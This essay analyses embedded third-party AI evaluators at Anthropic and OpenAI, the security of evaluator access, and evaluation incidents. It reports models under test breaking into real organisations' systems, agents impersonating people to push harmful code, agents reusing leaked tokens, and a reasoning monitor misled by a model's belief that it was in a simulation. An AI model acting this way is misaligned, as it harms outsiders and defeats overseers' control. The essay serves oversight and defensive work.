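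On 15 October, Anthropic announced a larger arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members use company hardware and have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can require narrow redactions.

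Anthropic compares the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, who have less access and more limited rights to publish.

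Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

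For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed limiting redactions to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The two standards may differ little in practice, since a developer can call almost anything about how it trains its models commercially sensitive.

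### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. Later that month OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then named four organisations on 16 November:

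| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, talks with researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the model's internals | Goodfire's own analysis platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
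| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts |

METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors as well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment.

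Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff work on site, using OpenAI's devices. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

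Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another restriction on Apollo Research. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

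### Does anyone get the weights?

OpenAI's list of what evaluators may receive includes "model checkpoints". A checkpoint contains the model's weights, but a developer can let someone use one without giving them the file. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers can serve checkpoints through an API, as they do released models. The descriptions of METR's and Apollo's access are compatible with that arrangement, and neither makes clear whether their staff can record activations or fine-tune a model themselves.

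Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. OpenAI says that Goodfire's researchers will use their platform to "analyze model internals". They can hardly do this without reading activations, so Goodfire almost certainly has some form of white-box access. As of January, no outsider had piloted such access on a closed model.

It is unclear from OpenAI's phrase whether Goodfire can read the weights themselves, or where its platform runs. If the platform runs beside the weights on OpenAI's machines, this is in-place access with the evaluator on site. If it ran on Goodfire's own servers, OpenAI would have to send out activations or weights, and a large enough collection of activations can reveal weights. The platform more likely runs on OpenAI's machines, because OpenAI requires a secure on-site environment.

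Transluce's terms list raw reasoning, tests and transcripts, but not weights or activations. METR's access at Anthropic depends on what the company's risk assessment team can access. If Anthropic restricts the weights to a small group of engineers, as RAND recommends, having the same access as the risk assessment team may not give METR access to the weights.

Nothing public indicates that any of these evaluators is allowed to take away a copy of the weights. Developers could remove the remaining doubt by stating whether each evaluator can read activations, run its own code alongside the weights, or open the weight files. Readers of the evaluators' reports would then know much more about what the tests could have found, with very little revealed that would help a thief.

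### Deeper access under stronger controls

Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding evaluators in the company lets them see more while the developer applies stronger security controls. Remote evaluators often have to log in over the internet, and an intruder who breaks into their network may be able to steal their credentials. This is most dangerous when the credentials open an interface to the model's internals. On site, the developer can use managed devices, escorts and secure rooms like those Volkov and colleagues proposed.

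Other industries already work this way. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to relevant systems. In American patent cases, one side's experts may examine the opponent's source code on the opponent's secured computers. They can't remove copies, and every inspection is logged. The patent cases are the better model for AI because someone who can read all of a model's weights can copy them. Read-only access protects a bank because nobody can move money by reading a ledger.

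The following numbers are invented to test the argument. Suppose an intruder has a 10 per cent chance a year of taking over an evaluator's own laptop, but a 1 per cent chance of taking over one that the developer manages. Suppose each internal tool the evaluator can use has a 0.5 per cent chance of giving the intruder a path to the weights. With 40 tools, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent.

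| Laptop | Tools | Yearly risk that an intruder reaches the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own | 1 | 0.05% |
| The evaluator's own | 40 | 1.8% |
| The developer's | 40 | 0.18% |
| The developer's | 8 | 0.04% |

With the same 40 tools, an embedded evaluator poses a tenth of the risk of a remote one, as Charnock and colleagues would expect. But few developers would have given a remote evaluator 40 internal tools. An embedded evaluator with 40 tools is more than three times as risky as one with the single connection that most evaluators have had until now, even though the laptop is ten times as safe. With eight tools, an embedded evaluator is slightly safer than one with that single connection.

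The number of connections matters about as much as the laptop and the locked room. Charnock and colleagues recommend limiting evaluators to the access comparable staff have. They also want developers to grant requests for further information by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. Granting requests by default helps the evaluation, but permissions will accumulate unless the developer removes them when the evaluator has finished with the question that required them.

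Embedding evaluators could also improve the protection of the weights. Charnock and colleagues list weight storage and access controls among the systems that evaluators could examine. Examining these could provide the outside check that the estimate of SL3 at leading developers lacks. The evaluator would need to see settings and logs, but not the weights. However, an evaluator who does this well will have a list of weaknesses that would be very useful to a thief. Until Anthropic fixed the flaws that METR found in March, anyone who knew of them could have used them to hide an agent's activity.

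### Dishonest insiders

The figures in the table cover only intruders who take over an honest evaluator's laptop, so they exclude dishonest evaluators, who already have one. Moving a dishonest evaluator into the developer's office makes bulk copying harder, because the developer controls the equipment, but it also lets them question colleagues and read more documents.

Employment does not guarantee honesty either. In October 2026, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. One unproven accusation can't show how often staff betray a developer, but it does show that a person can pass a company's hiring checks and later come under suspicion. Egress limits also don't stop a hidden microphone from recording secrets.

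How much six evaluators add to this risk depends on how many employees already have the same access. If 3,000 people can already use the same internal tools, six more increase the number of people who could steal the weights by 0.2 per cent. If only 30 people can use the weights, close to the limit that some of RAND's experts wanted, six evaluators with the same permissions increase the number by 20 per cent. This assumes that evaluators are about as trustworthy as employees, which seems fair because the same company vets both groups and they use the same equipment.

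Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to leave for a competitor immediately. A contract can require an evaluator to wait before joining one. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI has included cooling-off periods in its protocols.

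This is a sensible way to protect know-how, which loses value as the field advances, but it protects the weights much less, because someone who steals a copy can sell it without working for a competitor.

Know-how is also where embedding adds the most risk. Evaluators may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or see something on a colleague's screen. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating them away from work unrelated to the assessment. A developer that separates them too much will lose much of the benefit of embedding, because evaluators learn what to ask partly from chance conversations.

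### How much access is "employee-like"?

Transluce says that its access at OpenAI is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects to the limits on evaluators' contact with OpenAI staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators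 what they are missing.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

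Both descriptions can be accurate. Access to a training run's checkpoints and monitoring records is much deeper than what a query account provides, but far less than what an employee working on the same problem would have. The reply about missing standards is reasonable for a first pilot, but Altman's promise didn't depend on such standards.

On 29 September, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later it accepted "scoped rules of access" for its own pilot. It has warned readers that its reports will include questions it could not assess, so some findings may be inconclusive. It considers the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

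One of the claims Apollo will check is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator can disprove this with a single example, but needs nearly complete records to support it. Suppose there were three attempts, and the evaluator sees a random half of the records. The chance of missing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If the developer selects the records, the evaluator can't calculate that chance.

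METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had limited access when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI in July and August 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six. More permissions alone would not have given them time to read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They delegated much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

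### Independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit.

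Daily contact could make this worse. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and that organisations rotate their embedded staff where they can, or have non-embedded colleagues review the findings. They oppose excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, because few people have the necessary expertise. That is a fair point about who should do the work, but it does not address the complaint about authority.

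METR's record at Anthropic gives some reason for optimism. NPR reports that METR's November assessment prompted concern about how close leading developers are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Being friendly with Anthropic and working in its office did not stop METR from reaching a conclusion that was uncomfortable for the company, although outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it.

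Goodfire is in a weaker position to act as a public check. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This doesn't make its research less useful to OpenAI, but the research is likely to be closer to technical help than to an independent assessment.

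Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Embedded work is especially hard to repeat because it depends on live systems that change and on conversations that nobody else heard.

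The power to revoke access is the hardest part to settle. Bank examiners have a legal right to be in the building, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A developer has to be able to shut off any account immediately if it suspects theft, but it could use the same power to remove a critic. An agreement could allow immediate suspension for specified security reasons, require the developer to notify its board's oversight committee the same day, and set a deadline for restoring access or explaining the refusal.

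### What the limits protect

The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI combine measures against theft with measures that keep trade secrets or protect the company's reputation. Their likely effects are quite different:

| Limit | Protection against weight theft | What else it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Company laptops, used on site | Strong | Documents and source code |
| Only the tools the job requires | Strong | Training methods |
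| Approval of each evaluator | Moderate, if it screens for security risks | The company, if it rejects likely critics |
| No access to staff chat | Slight | Plans, know-how and embarrassing remarks |
| A list of approved employees | Slight | Know-how, and control over what staff reveal |
| Cooling-off periods | Slight | Know-how |
| Redaction of reports | Slight | Trade secrets and reputation |
| No results on internal-only models | None | Product plans and reputation |

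Whether to give evaluators access to staff chat is a harder decision than critics suggest, because chat can contain passwords and other details that help an intruder. A developer could give evaluators only the channels relevant to their work and search those channels for passwords first, as it should already do for its own employees.

Redacting a report does little to protect the weights, since even a long report is far too small to contain them. A report could still help a thief if it described an open security hole, which is a good reason to remove that passage or delay it until the developer has fixed the problem. Anthropic gave a different reason for its redactions in November, the risk of helping other developers. That concern is legitimate because training techniques can be worth nearly as much to a rival as a finished model. But a developer that redacts for this reason should say so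 and not call it security.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is the hardest limit to defend on security grounds. Revealing that such a model deceives its testers would not help anyone get its weights. Outside scrutiny also matters most for these models, since internal models at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Transluce can report such a result to the Safety and Security Committee, but the people whose systems the next model might attack won't be able to read it.

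## Evaluators' own systems and the models they test

Embedded evaluators use the developer's laptops, but many outside evaluations run on the evaluator's own equipment. The developer's firewalls cover only the developer's network, so they don't protect the evaluator's laptops, rented cloud servers, keys for querying models, or test transcripts.

A carmaker has the same difficulty with a supplier's computers, but AI evaluators also have to contain the models they are testing. In July and August 2026, several developers and evaluators disclosed that models under test had reached real systems on the internet.

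### Why intruders might choose the evaluator

Suppose an outside evaluator with a few dozen staff tests unreleased models for four developers. An intruder who wants early access to all four models could attack four companies with large security teams, or just the evaluator. The evaluator may hold API keys from all four developers and transcripts from all four tests, including raw reasoning that a rival could use for distillation. Each developer can limit what the evaluator's account may do, but none of them controls the network where the keys are stored.

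Hurel and colleagues assign some security controls to the developer, some to the evaluator and some to both. One of their examples shows the limits of what a developer can do alone. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that a company under contract with Anthropic had left a folder open to the public, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Nobody is known to have misused the folder. Anthropic's own firewalls could not have blocked access to it.

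The damage from a break-in at an evaluator depends on the evaluator's access to the model, and is greatest if the evaluator holds its own copy of the weights. If the developer meets SL3 but the evaluator meets only SL1, a professional hacker can go after the evaluator's copy instead of the developer's.

### METR's confidentiality policy

METR (2026) reported in February that it protects what developers share with it by sorting information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an evaluation know which developer supplied the model and when the tests will take place. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is. Only they can query it or read its answers, and each evaluation has a private copy of the code.

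The policy also covers leaks in conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, and about prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR has no access to one model can reveal something, because people may draw conclusions when staff refuse to say the same about another.

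METR's technical controls resemble those of a zero trust network. Staff need a phishing-resistant login and, for most services, an approved device. METR's computers run only programs on an approved list, and its systems check permission for each request to a model.

The silos matter because an intruder could steal any staff member's login. Suppose an evaluator has 50 staff, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of having their login stolen. If all 50 can read a developer's transcripts, the chance that a stolen login exposes them in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If only five can, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. Silos help much less against an intruder who takes over the central login system, which METR uses for everyone, as most organisations do.

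METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls on a single date. A Type II audit would test whether the controls worked over several months.

### The attacks on METR

In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one of them, in March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the software disabled its login check, and an intruder found the server and stole an API key for public models. Over three weeks, the intruder used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free.

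That averages about $29,000 a day, but METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from their own tests, and they had no bill to alert them. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

The thief did not get into any unreleased models, because the researcher had no access to them. METR's separation of sensitive work from ordinary work therefore limited the damage. But the key was on a server that METR did not manage, so METR had the same problem with that server that developers have with evaluators' networks.

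In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. While it investigated, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data.

Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have exposed unpublished results. The viewer's database should have contained only results from public models, but METR had accidentally included some from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the viewer in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. METR now keeps public services in a separate environment from its internal systems, which protects sensitive transcripts only if staff keep them out of the public environment.

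METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information to the attackers. The May campaign is good evidence that intruders target evaluators, a claim that had previously rested mostly on reasoning. But two incidents at one unusually open organisation can't show how often evaluators are compromised.

### What a TISAX for evaluators would check

Car suppliers keep drawings of unreleased cars on their own computers. The ENX Association, which oversees the European carmakers' network, also runs TISAX (Trusted Information Security Assessment Exchange). ENX approves outside firms to assess suppliers' information security against a common standard with several levels. Carmakers can then rely on a shared assessment instead of each inspecting the same supplier.

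An equivalent for AI evaluators could grade its checks by what the evaluator holds, with each level including the ones above it:

| What the evaluator holds | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|
| Keys to public models | Expiry dates, spending alerts, no keys on personal servers |
| Keys to unreleased or helpful-only models, and transcripts | Approved devices, vetted staff, separate storage for each developer |
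| Logins to machines beside the weights | Dedicated laptops, and resistance to a hired team of attackers |
| A copy of the weights | The same security level as the developer |

This would save a small evaluator from answering separate security questionnaires from four developers, and a developer could no longer cite vague security concerns to refuse access to an evaluator that had passed. An assessment every year or two would still miss some problems, such as METR's exposed server, which was open to the public for only several days.

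The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR helped launch (METR, 2026), could host such a standard alongside AEF-1. However, it is a group of evaluators, and developers may not trust a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. If developers ran the scheme alone, they could use it to exclude their critics. A board with both evaluators and developers seems better, similar to ENX's board, which includes carmakers such as BMW and suppliers such as Bosch.

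Every level would also need a check of whether the evaluator can confine the model it is testing, a check that carmakers have no reason to make.

### Internet access by mistake

Evaluators often test a model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The model usually runs on the developer's servers. The evaluator's software sends it the task through an API and runs the commands it returns on a machine in the test environment. The model can therefore act on anything that machine can reach.

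Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in an environment built by Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In four of the six, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real website, where Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

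Anthropic's search missed some transcripts. Its staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting files for METR in August (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta disclosed a similar case, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considers all four developers' cases part of the same issue. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces that issue to a single test scenario. But Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the common cause was more likely the open connection than the choice of a company name. Either way, one evaluator's error affected four developers, however well each had segmented its own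 network.

Such behaviour was rare enough to be easy to miss. Irregular puts it at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first count gives a similar picture:

141,006 runs ÷ 6 ≈ 23,500 runs per break-in

Someone who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 0.4 per cent chance of seeing a break-in. But evaluators run these exercises thousands of times, often within two or three days. At the same rate, 10,000 runs would have about a 35 per cent chance of producing at least one break-in.

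### Was the model or the set-up to blame?

Constantin argues that a misconfigured environment points to a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four developers losing control of four models would show something about what models can do. Irregular similarly stressed that nothing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found that Irregular's description conflicted with that of Anthropic, which said one model had gone to "extensive lengths" to carry out its attack.

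Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. Anthropic now attributes them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers reran parts of the transcript from Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried them most, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more willing to admit that it might cause harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

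That is a convincing reason to doubt the models' excuse, but it doesn't show that the set-up was sound. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. An evaluator cannot know before a test how a new model will behave, so the barrier has to hold whether the model is reckless or confused.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute, by contrast, had deliberately given agents internet access during a hacking exercise so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

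AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

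The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. This is far above the rate in Anthropic's review of its own tests, but the exercises differed and AISI's runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but they could still reach one another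 through the open internet.

AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general security alarm flagged unusual outgoing data. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. No one had been using a monitor designed for the exercise.

Checking the configuration would have prevented Irregular's incidents but not AISI's, because AISI's connection was open by design. AISI needed limits on what the agents could do with it.

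### What the organisations changed

Irregular disabled the affected test and began reviewing more model actions by hand. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

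OpenAI promised on 4 August to review how it identifies high-risk outside tests, decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets the conditions for stopping a test. It also planned clearer rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI gave no details of finished changes at the time.

Anthropic went further in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It admitted that a company-wide security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those by third parties. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under a set of practices that it asked every evaluator testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt:

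- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and evaluators verify this before each evaluation.
- Evaluators first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision.
- They confirm that the task has a permitted solution.
- The prompt states which systems the model may use and which it may not.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside those limits.

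Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because these still apply if someone misconfigures the network. "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and a model may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the simulation.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect. This monitor reliably caught the behaviour when staff tried it on the earlier incidents. Another type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A firewall that blocks all outgoing connections cannot be misled in this way because it does not rely on the model's reasoning.

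Anthropic's practices apply to cyber evaluations, a scope that may be too narrow. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October during an alignment evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data. Any test that lets an agent act over many steps probably needs similar limits.

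### Restricting traffic in both directions

An extranet's rules mainly limit what a partner can send into the host's network. A test environment also has to limit what the model can send out:

| Traffic | Usual extranet rule | Rule for a test environment |
|---|---|---|
| From the partner to the host | Allow listed services | Allow listed services |
| From the model to the internet | None | Block by default |
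| From the model to the evaluator's other systems | None | Block |
| From one test run to another | None | Block, including through public websites |
| From the model back to the developer | None | Allow only its exchanges with the API |

The last of these connections has to stay open because the model's answers come through it. If the API key is stored in the sandbox, a misbehaving model could use it to send requests that the evaluator never approved, perhaps to start more copies of itself. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to keep the key outside the sandbox. A small relay program can add the key to each request as it leaves, so the model never sees the key. The relay can also reject any request that isn't part of the test.

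Blocking the internet makes some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, since real attackers use the internet. Evaluators can copy common tools into the sandbox beforehand, which would cover much of what AISI wanted. If a test needs a live website, the firewall can allow downloads from that site and block uploads and account creation. The evaluator would learn less about how the model would behave with full access, but the test would not put outsiders at risk.

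None of the primary reports describes a theft of weights. Anthropic says that in the three incidents it disclosed in July, Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape. The tests ran on infrastructure that had no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. AISI found that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems, and Irregular has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems.

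These incidents therefore didn't test the barriers around the weights. In-place evaluations could test them if the developer let an agent run commands on a machine that also holds the model. An open connection from that machine would give the agent a possible route for sending out its own weights. Developers can avoid this by running the agent's commands in a separate zone that exchanges only prompts and answers with the machines that hold the weights. They should also block outgoing traffic from both zones by default, as Anthropic now does on its computing clusters.
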